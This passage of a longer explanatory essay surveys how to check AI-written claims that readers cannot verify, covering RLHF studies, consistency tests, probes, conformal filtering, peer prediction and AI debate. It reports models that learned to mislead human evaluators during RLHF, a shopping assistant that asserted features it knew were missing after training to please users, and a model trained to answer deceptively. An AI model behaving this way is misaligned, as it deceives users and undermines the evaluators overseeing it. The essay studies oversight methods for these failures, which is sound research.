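The best-known experiment with human evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually rewards a model for answers that a separate program predicts people would approve. Wen and colleagues trained two small models, now long outdated, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, with the story available, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

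Training made people approve more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more often correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate of false acceptances rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for the stories and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. Some wrong programs from after training passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas those from before training typically failed the first one.

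Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story experiment. The program that scored the answers was not given the story. The model received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases lacked enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore learn to sound right much more easily than to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran one version with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

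They attribute the original result in that version entirely to the missing text, but their evidence doesn't support this. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as scores rose, so the newer model or one of the other changes must explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the tests with people. The programming experiment had milder problems, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short.

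A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the scoring program because real people don't have time to check long articles. That is true of some evaluators, but even a hurried person can look up one passage, which the program could not do. The story experiment is therefore evidence about training in which the evaluator has no source, and much weaker evidence about ordinary training.

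### Tests that hold back the truth

An experimenter can measure how people judge uncheckable claims by comparing their judgments with a source they can't see. Wen and colleagues did something similar by taking their correct answers from readers with no time limit and from much larger sets of program tests. Some experiments on AI debate use the same design, withholding a text from the judge.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, in which an AI shopping assistant advised simulated customers who could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, so they could tell whether its claims were justified. The table shows how often a small model, Llama 3 8B, said the product had the feature the customer wanted, before and after training to satisfy users.

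| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a product has the feature, and the assistant knows whether it does. Before training, a favorable claim from the assistant would raise that probability to 88%. After training, the same claim would raise it to only 59%, and the customer couldn't tell from the claim itself that it was less reliable. This training aimed at immediate satisfaction, so the change is probably larger than ordinary training would cause.

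Medical notes would suit the same design. Suppose a program listens to a consultation and writes a note, which another doctor later reads without the recording. Researchers could keep the recordings, with the patients' consent, and ask doctors to mark any statement in the notes that they doubt. Imagine that 950 of 1,000 statements match the recordings and 50 do not, and that the doctors accept 930 of the matching statements and 40 of the others. Their false acceptance rate is 80%. Of the 970 statements they accept, 4.1% do not match the recordings, compared with 5% before the review, so the review has barely helped. The recordings would also show what the notes left out, but not whether what the patient said was true.

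For some claims, the experimenter can instead wait for the truth. Later filings could settle many of the memos' claims about later events. But the AI systems wrote the memos in the summer of 2026 about quarters as far back as the start of 2023, so they may have learned of some of those events in training. A filing would then confirm what the model remembered rather than predicted. The test is sound only if nobody knew the outcome when the model wrote its answer.

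### When such a test carries over to real use

The hidden claims in the test need to resemble the claims that people can't check in practice. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the experimenter can only use claims that some source can confirm or refute. A test based on recorded consultations may be good evidence about the model's claims on unrecorded ones in the same clinic. It is much weaker evidence about the model's claims on what Halvik wrote to his sister, since the model had a conversation to work from in the clinic and perhaps nothing to work from for Halvik's words.

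The errors also need to arise in the same way. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It identified the flawed program in a pair about 99% of the time when the programs came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On programs from Wen and colleagues' own experiment, it did little better than guessing. Success on deliberately created errors is therefore weak evidence about errors that arise in other ways.

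Evaluators should have the same time, tools and incentives as the people who use the text in practice. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgments, but a busy doctor reading a note gets no such bonus. Developers also need to repeat the test after further training, especially if that training rewards the model for winning approval from similar evaluators, because the remaining errors may then be harder to see.

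Even when these conditions hold, the share of accepted claims that are wrong may differ between checkable and uncheckable claims, because it depends on how many claims were wrong before anyone judged them. If the program in the medical example made errors in 20% of statements instead of 5%, and the doctors accepted accurate and inaccurate statements at the same rates as before, 17% of the statements they accepted would be wrong.

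## Testing an answer without a source, by repetition and consistency

Tests that hide the truth from evaluators mainly help researchers and developers. A reader who wants to know whether Halvik wrote to his sister has only the text and a model to question. A model that learned a fact from many documents should give the same answer if the reader repeats the question, rewords it, or asks about something that follows from the fact. If the model invented the detail, it will often give a different answer when asked again. Passing such a test is evidence for a claim only to the extent that true claims pass more often than false ones.

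### Asking the same question ten times

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model answer the same request several times. It then scores each sentence of the original answer by how much the new answers disagree with it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists five ways to measure the disagreement, from comparing word sequences to asking a language model to judge it.

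Two answers can use different words and still agree. Semantic entropy, best known from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues, therefore groups answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a separate model decides. "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" count as one answer. If p(cᵢ) is the total probability of the answers in group i, then, as *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) explains,

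SE = −Σᵢ p(cᵢ) log p(cᵢ)

A reader who can't see the model's probabilities can use each group's share of the answers instead.

Suppose a reader asks ten times what year Halvik told his sister he meant to emigrate. Four answers give 1902, three give 1903, two give 1899 and one gives 1905. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28. The reader then asks ten times when Halvik became keeper. Nine answers give 1899 and one gives 1898, so the entropy is 0.33. Ten identical answers would score 0, and ten different ones would score 2.30.

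The score is for the question as a whole, so the answers 1902 and 1905 both get 1.28, although one of them may be right. The score also has no natural cut-off, so someone has to choose one using questions whose answers are known.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy can detect only some false answers. Farquhar and colleagues call the ones it can detect confabulations, arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned a false date from its training data, it may give that date every time it is asked.

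### Long answers and long reasoning

A biography contains many claims, and ten biographies of the same person will differ even if all are accurate. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, report that most existing methods suit short answers and work poorly on long ones. Scoring individual claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. A simple method that checks whether each new answer as a whole supports a claim did at least as well as more complex ones.

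This method is less reliable for minor details. If none of the new biographies mentions how Halvik drank his coffee, the claim looks unsupported, but a writer could easily leave out such a small detail even if it were true. Asking about the detail directly avoids the problem.

Semantic entropy has worked only moderately well on long texts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), it ranked a false detail as more suspicious than a true one 68% of the time for Meta's Llama 3.3, compared with 50% for guessing.

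Detectors that do well in tests on long reasoning may not be judging the reasoning itself. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, gave detectors ten written solutions to each problem. In one experiment, they replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning alone, and in another, they deleted the final answers. A detector that judges the reasoning should still be able to tell good solutions from bad, but several did much worse, which suggests that they had relied on the final answers.

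So if ten runs of a model all give the verdict that Halvik's proof is sound, the reader learns that the verdict is stable but learns very little about the steps of the proof. Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector detects signs of trouble in the reasoning, such as increasing use of words like "perhaps". It was more robust, but they stress that it does not check whether each step is valid.

### Answers that have to fit together

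Repetition uses only one question at a time. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a more general test. Let x₁ to xₙ be questions and f(x) the model's answer to question x. P is a relation between the questions, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must have whenever P holds. A consistent model satisfies

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

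For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament, it should have given the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gave only a 40% chance of getting through, at least one forecast was wrong, and anyone could have seen this before the tournament began. The check does not show which forecast was wrong.

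Inconsistency between answers sometimes shows how large the error must be. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that more than half of US senators will be women in 2035, and a 70% chance that half or fewer will be. The two add up to 130% when they should add up to 100%, so at least one is off by 15 percentage points or more.

Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models that are long outdated. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1, and the table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2.

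| Check | What consistent forecasts must satisfy | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | The same question gets the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Order in time | For example, a world record never gets worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

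The last row looks worse partly because its score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 is enough to reach 0.2.

A model can also improve on one check without becoming more consistent overall. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failure rate on opposites fell to 2.9%, but rose to 17.3% on rewording and 68.6% on Bayes' rule. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass all three checks by answering 50% to every question about probabilities.

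### Neighboring questions

A model that knows a fact well usually knows related facts too. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, used this to study how firmly models hold their answers. They collected 2,000 questions and, for each, about eight related questions with known answers. Let p₀ be the share of attempts in which a model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ its shares for the m related questions. The score is

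p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

A model that always gets the main question right, and gets three related ones right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, scores 0.74.

The researchers then tried to mislead the models, for example by showing them other AI agents that agreed on a wrong answer. The first experiment used 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Given misleading material, the model got only 33.8% right. Later experiments used milder pressure and compared answers with high and low scores. Under pressure from other agents, the same model kept 82% accuracy on the highest-scoring 35% of questions and 71% on the lowest-scoring 35%.

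Asking related questions therefore gives information that repetition misses. But these experiments started from answers that were nearly all correct, so they show which correct answers are fragile, not that false answers come with inconsistent answers to related questions. Computing the score also requires the right answers to the related questions, which a reader may not have for someone as obscure as Halvik. If the staff register names the keeper before him, the reader can at least ask the model about that man.

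### Cross-examining a model in fresh sessions

A reader can combine these tests. The table gives some questions about the Halvik passage.

| Question | Answer that fits the passage |
|---|---|
| When did Teodor Halvik become keeper on Skarn? | 1899 |
| How old was he when he took the post? | 27 or 28 |
| Who kept the Skarn light in 1910? | Halvik |
| What plans did Halvik have in 1902? | To emigrate |

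Each question should go into a new conversation, with any memory of earlier conversations switched off. Otherwise, the original passage is part of the model's input, and the model can repeat it. Xu and colleagues found that such material can strongly influence an answer. For the same reason, the question should not contain the claim. Asking "Did Halvik write to his sister in 1902 about emigrating?" encourages the model to answer yes.

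It also helps to switch off web search. If the model searches, ten matching answers may all come from one page, and the reader would do better to open that page. SAC3, a method the 2025 survey describes, rewords the question and also puts it to other models to catch errors that one model repeats. A reader can do the same, though different models often make the same mistakes.

The reader can add a control question about something invented, such as a letter from Halvik to a brother in 1905. If the model readily describes that letter too, its account of the letter to the sister deserves little trust. If the reader asks when Halvik wrote to his sister and the model answers "I don't know", that is also a reason to doubt the date, because the passage stated it without hedging.

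These checks take time but no expertise, so they make most sense for important claims that the reader can't look up. A claim whose details keep changing needs a source before anyone relies on it.

### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a small program that learns to predict from these numbers whether the model is writing something false. Developers train it on texts in which someone has already marked the true and false details. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, whereas repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, according to *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026).

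*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* compares probes with simpler tests on long answers from Llama 3.3.

| Test | Ranked a false detail as more suspicious than a true one | False details caught when 10% of true ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 68% | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 74% | 37% |
| Simple probe | 89% | 70% |
| Probe with small additions to the model | 93% | 78% |

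*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar advantage with a smaller model. A simple probe scored 90% on the measure in the first column, compared with 51% for uncertainty about the next word.

Even the best probe would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 details in a set of texts are false. At the setting in the last column, the probe would flag 78 of the false details and 90 of the true ones. More than half of its warnings would be wrong, but the warnings would still narrow down what to check.

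Probes are trained on details that somebody could verify, so their accuracy on uncheckable claims is uncertain. They may also fail on new kinds of error, as the detector that Wen and colleagues tested did. Some probes are trained to predict semantic entropy instead of truth, which takes less compute than measuring it directly but presumably still misses errors that a model repeats. Most readers can't use probes because the companies behind the leading chatbots don't give outsiders access to their models' internal activity.

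### Deleting claims to meet a target error rate

A score for each claim is more useful with a rule for which claims to delete. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, took such a rule from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics. Their program splits an answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those below a cut-off. In their main version, the score is the number of times the claim recurs in five new answers.

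The cut-off is set using answers that people have already checked. Suppose a developer has nine such answers and wants at least 80% of future answers to contain no false claims after filtering. For each of the nine, the developer finds the lowest cut-off such that no false claims remain at that cut-off or any higher one. The developer then uses the eighth-lowest of these nine cut-offs.

This works because a tenth answer of the same kind is equally likely to need the lowest of the ten cut-offs, the highest, or any in between. The eighth of the original nine is therefore high enough with probability 8/10. In general, with n checked answers and a permitted error rate α, the developer uses the cut-off in position

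k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4. Before filtering, only about a quarter of its biographies were free of claims they judged false or unverifiable. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but removed about half of the claims. On mathematical problems, deleting about a tenth of the steps raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

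The guarantee is an average over many answers, so it does not give any particular text an 80% chance of being correct. A system that wrote about famous and obscure people equally often could meet an 80% target by being right 95% of the time about the famous ones and 65% of the time about the obscure ones. The guarantee also depends on which answers the developer checked. When Mohri and Hashimoto set the cut-off with different groups of 25 answers, the actual rate typically varied by about 9 percentage points. Finally, the guarantee uses the checkers' definition of "correct". Here they accepted subjective claims and rejected other claims they could not verify with Google, so the program learned to remove unsupported claims as well as false ones.

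### When the guarantee fails

The reasoning about the tenth answer holds only if that answer comes from the same kind of source as the other nine. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They set the cut-off with claims from GPT-4 and applied it to a small Qwen3 model. The share of correct answers could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics and at strict targets, even though the models had reference texts to work from, which should have made the task easier.

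They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the answers used to set the cut-off solved this, but the stricter cut-off removed every claim from many more answers.

An empty answer counts as correct because it contains nothing false. This can make a strict guarantee misleading. If 95% of a system's answers are guaranteed to be free of errors and 60% are empty, the 5% that may contain errors could all be among the other 40%. One in eight non-empty answers could then contain a false claim. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers are empty and how accurate the rest are.

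### Predicting another model's answer

Peer prediction is a method that economists developed to encourage honest reviews when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer a question. A further model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another's. If A is the answer being scored and B is the answer being predicted, A earns

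log P(B given A) − log P(B)

For example, if reading A raises the expert's probability for B from 10% to 40%, A scores log 4, or 1.39. If the probability instead falls to 5%, A scores −0.69. The full score is the sum of these results over all the models and experts.

The answers do not have to agree, because a correct answer may help the expert predict a mistaken one. Someone who understands a difficult problem can often predict where others will go wrong. Under the theory's assumptions, which include shared background beliefs, a model that expects the others to be honest can't raise its expected score by being dishonest.

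The method worked even with very weak experts. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on peer prediction scores, which recovered most of the loss, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

But the results varied greatly by subject. The correlation between a model's average score in a field and its accuracy there was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. This suggests that the scores are a poor guide to whether a biography is accurate.

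Scores for individual answers were also weak evidence. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 using the best expert and −0.16 using the largest one. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that can explain only part of the shortfall. A normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8. So far, the method looks more useful for comparing or training models than for deciding whether to accept a claim.

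### Why occasional checks can work better

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, criticize peer prediction using the example of students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see its length at a glance. If all the students grade by length, their grades will match, and a system that rewards them for predicting one another will reward them well. Such a system can't distinguish careful reading from an easier signal that everyone shares. Gao and colleagues prove that for any such system, there are situations in which every student does better by using the easy signal.

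They propose a simpler system. A teacher grades some essays at random and rewards students for matching the teacher's grades. On all other essays, the students receive a fixed reward. If careful reading costs a student c, and raises the expected reward on a checked essay by g, it is worthwhile when the teacher checks at least a share

p = c / g

of the essays. With a cost of 1 point and a gain of 5, the teacher has to check 20%.

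Adding peer prediction can increase the number of checks needed. Suppose everyone else grades by length, and on unchecked essays a student earns 4 points for doing the same but only 2 for grading carefully. Careful grading is now worthwhile only if 5p − 2(1 − p) is at least 1, so the teacher has to check about 43% of the essays. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, making honest grading the best outcome for everyone takes at least as many checks with any of the widely applicable peer prediction systems they knew of as with the simpler system.

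If developers trained language models on such scores, the models could learn similar shortcuts, such as repeating a popular misconception. The experiments by Qiu and colleagues somewhat support this worry. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. The scoring was more resistant to deception with a smaller expert.

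Checks against the truth also have a limitation. Gao and colleagues assume that a student treats every essay the same way, but students who knew which essays the teacher would never grade could be careless with those and careful with the rest. Similarly, checking the dates in biographies may teach a model to be accurate about dates without making it more careful about private letters.

### Errors that repeat and true answers that change

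All of these tests can pass a false claim if the model repeats it. An early invention can make later ones more stable, because the model builds on what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series, so a detector would be less likely to flag them. Overall, these later claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones, though the ratio fell from about six in the smallest model to about two in the largest.

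If a model has invented Halvik's letter, it may be quite consistent about where he meant to go. A reader should ask an open question about his plans, without mentioning the letter, before asking about the destination.

Comparing several models does not remove the problem, because they can make the same mistake, as they did in the Colombian law test, and a reader may take their agreement as confirmation.

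True claims can also fail a consistency test, because a change of wording may change the answer. When Fluri and colleagues reworded forecasting questions, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large differences they found. They also tested a small model that predicted whether legal cases involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact the model relied on most, without changing its meaning, reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

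Even very strong systems can be inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling should not change the value the program gives it, but on a scale from −1 to 1, the values differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of such positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A reader who treated every small change as a failure would reject many good evaluations.

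Consistency is stronger evidence against some kinds of error than others. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and 90% of true claims pass a cross-examination. If 30% of false claims also pass, passing raises the probability that the claim is true to 75%. If the false claims are popular misconceptions and 80% of them pass, the probability rises only to 53%.

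## Help for the evaluator from explanations, critics and debate

If a reader has questioned a model about Halvik's proof and still can't tell whether the proof is sound, an AI system might explain it, mark steps that may be wrong, or argue against it while a second system defends it. This help is useful only if it widens the gap between how often the reader accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

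### Error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure this. They define error verifiability as the degree to which the explanation that comes with an answer lets a reader judge whether the answer is correct. For each answer, they collect one verdict from a rater who sees only the answer and another from a rater who also sees the explanation. The first verdict and the truth together sort the answers into four groups:

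- right answers that the first rater accepted
- right answers that the first rater rejected
- wrong answers that the first rater rejected
- wrong answers that the first rater accepted

If v₁ to v₄ are the shares of these groups that the second rater judges correctly, then

v_bal = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a reader accepts everything it writes. Then 90% of the reader's verdicts are correct, but the score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, the same as for guessing.

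Zhu and colleagues used language models to rate answers to mathematical and factual questions. Training that made two small models much more accurate hardly changed their scores. One stage, training on people's preferences, made some errors harder to catch. Of one model's wrong arithmetic answers that the first rater had accepted, the second rater caught 72% before this stage and 60% after it.

Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores. This may be partly because a strong model gets only hard questions wrong, and errors on hard questions are difficult to see however the explanation is worded. Sorting the answers by the first verdict only roughly corrects for this. The scores of very accurate models also depend on few errors. If a model gets 95% of 200 questions right, its ten wrong answers determine half of its score.

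The researchers then rewrote the explanations without changing the answers. Simpler language and clearer structure did not consistently help. Adding uncertain wording to the answers the models were least confident in did not help much either, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong.

Two methods worked better because they added information. In mathematics, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the scores of three small models by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the explanation and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09. The reader then depends on the stronger model's verdicts, which may also be wrong.

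Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on 40 mathematical problems. The students correctly judged 83.6% of answers without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 150 judgments with explanations and 150 without. The students could also probably solve many of the problems themselves.

Language models that had to give a verdict immediately gained much more from explanations, improving from 55.0% to 84.8%. But they did just as well without an explanation (85.0%) if they could reason first. The explanation may have helped mainly by supplying reasoning the models had no chance to do themselves.

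### Explanations that defend the answer

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how harmful this can be when people are meant to look for errors. They had 162 people check AI-written answers to questions about three wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Some people had the full article, others had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the rest had only an AI system's explanation of the answer.

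If people accepted a share a of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, then

share accepted = 0.7a + 0.3w

share judged correctly = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w, which appears in the last column of the table.

| What people had | Average time | Judged correctly | Accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
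| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

People accepted more than twice as many wrong answers with an explanation as with the full article. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because most answers were right, and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

The instructions probably explain much of the effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. But they had told the AI to explain why the answer was appropriate, although it sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. Participants therefore relied on an advocate they believed was an independent checker. An explanation from a system told to look for errors might have done less harm.

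### Marking or hiding doubtful passages

A developer can also mark or remove the parts of a text that are likely to be wrong. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested both on 148 employees of their company, IBM. The participants read old ChatGPT biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong, then judged whether a statement from the original biography was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page.

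| Display | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Unmarked text | 78% |
| False passages highlighted | 66% |
| True passages highlighted | 78% |
| False passages replaced by "[..]" | 86% |
| False passages made vague | 90% |

The last display would turn "moving to Paris in 1950" into "moving to another country in the 1950s". Both ways of hiding errors did significantly better than highlighting them, but neither did significantly better than the unmarked text, so the experiment does not establish that hiding errors helps. It is also unclear why highlighting errors did so badly. People who saw the highlighted errors opened Wikipedia least often, 37% of the time compared with 56 to 60% for the others, but this too could be chance.

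Human checkers had already identified the false passages, but a real detector makes mistakes. If 10% of a text's details are false, deleting everything flagged by the best probe described earlier would cut that share to 2.6%, but would also remove a tenth of the true details.

Participants trusted the system more when it hid its errors, which was reasonable because no known errors were left. A real detector would miss some errors, so some of that trust would be misplaced. A claim that is still false after being made vague is also harder to refute.

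### Debate and consultancy

The reader of an AI text usually hears from only one expert, unlike Goldman's novice, who hears two disagree. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, and it provides the second expert. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, each trying to convince a judge who knows less than they do. The method should favor the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

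Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. However, an ordinary chatbot isn't assigned the wrong answer half the time, so open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers, is closer to that person's situation.

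### Judges who never see the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made ordinary people non-experts by hiding a text from them. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only a question about it and two answers. General knowledge hardly helped because the story was fictional, so judges usually began close to 50% on each answer.

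Debaters could quote short passages, and the software highlighted each genuine quotation. The judge could therefore trust that the quoted words were in the text, though a debater could still choose a misleading passage. In a debate, the opponent could then quote the sentence that gave the passage a different meaning.

After each round, the judge could stop or ask for another. The judge's score was

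log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Raising p from 80% to 90% gains 0.17 points, enough to pay for three more rounds. The formula rewards judges for stating their real confidence and for stopping when more argument is unlikely to help.

Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, and 74% of the time with human consultants, even though the consultancies were longer. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, while the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the debates they got wrong. Debate had no significant advantage when GPT-4 argued instead of people.

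Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage for debate when the debaters were AI models. They used the same kind of stories and a program that verified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model chose the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

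In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. More persuasive consultants, who had no opponent to challenge a wrong answer, made the judges less accurate.

These models are long outdated. The judges could not read the story, but they had the unusual advantage of being certain that a quoted sentence was in it.

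### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o wrote the arguments and cited reference texts.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics, though the skeptics' result could be due to chance.

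Combining the study's figures shows why consultancy failed. People reached the right verdict about 84% of the time when the consultant defended it, but only about 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one. Of the people who were right at the start, only about half stayed right after a consultant argued against them.

### When the adviser is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a situation closer to everyday use. They told participants that the AI system was usually but not always correct, and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

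In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, without using any other source. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Participants began at 55% accuracy and finished at 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

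The two-sided arguments made people more cautious. On average, participants who read them multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the others. Those who read the two-sided arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. The accuracy comparison was not part of the original plan, so it needs repeating, but it concerns the cases where a reader most needs help.

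The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help. A separate group of ten people who researched with no AI help also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 main participants.

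Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any claim in the argument may have made people more confident in its conclusion. Any partial check carries the same risk. A reader who confirms Halvik's dates may feel surer about the proof, although the dates have no bearing on whether it is sound.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. Successful conversations averaged 4.5 messages from the person, and unsuccessful ones averaged 5.6. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest.

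Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, while a model is right on 70% of every kind of question. Alone, the person scores 65%. If they trust the model only when unsure, they score 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79% without detecting a single error in an unfamiliar subject. The data do not prove that this happened, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear in the 2022 experiment's reading-comprehension task.

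### Experiments with newer models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and there was no hidden text to quote from. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

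Carro and colleagues report that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy was about 50%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is still low. It probably means that 53 of 92 people were right, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The benefit also carried over to related questions, but that gain was so small that it could be due to chance. Accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when several people judged each debate and the researchers took a weighted vote.

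AI judges had mixed results after reading debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

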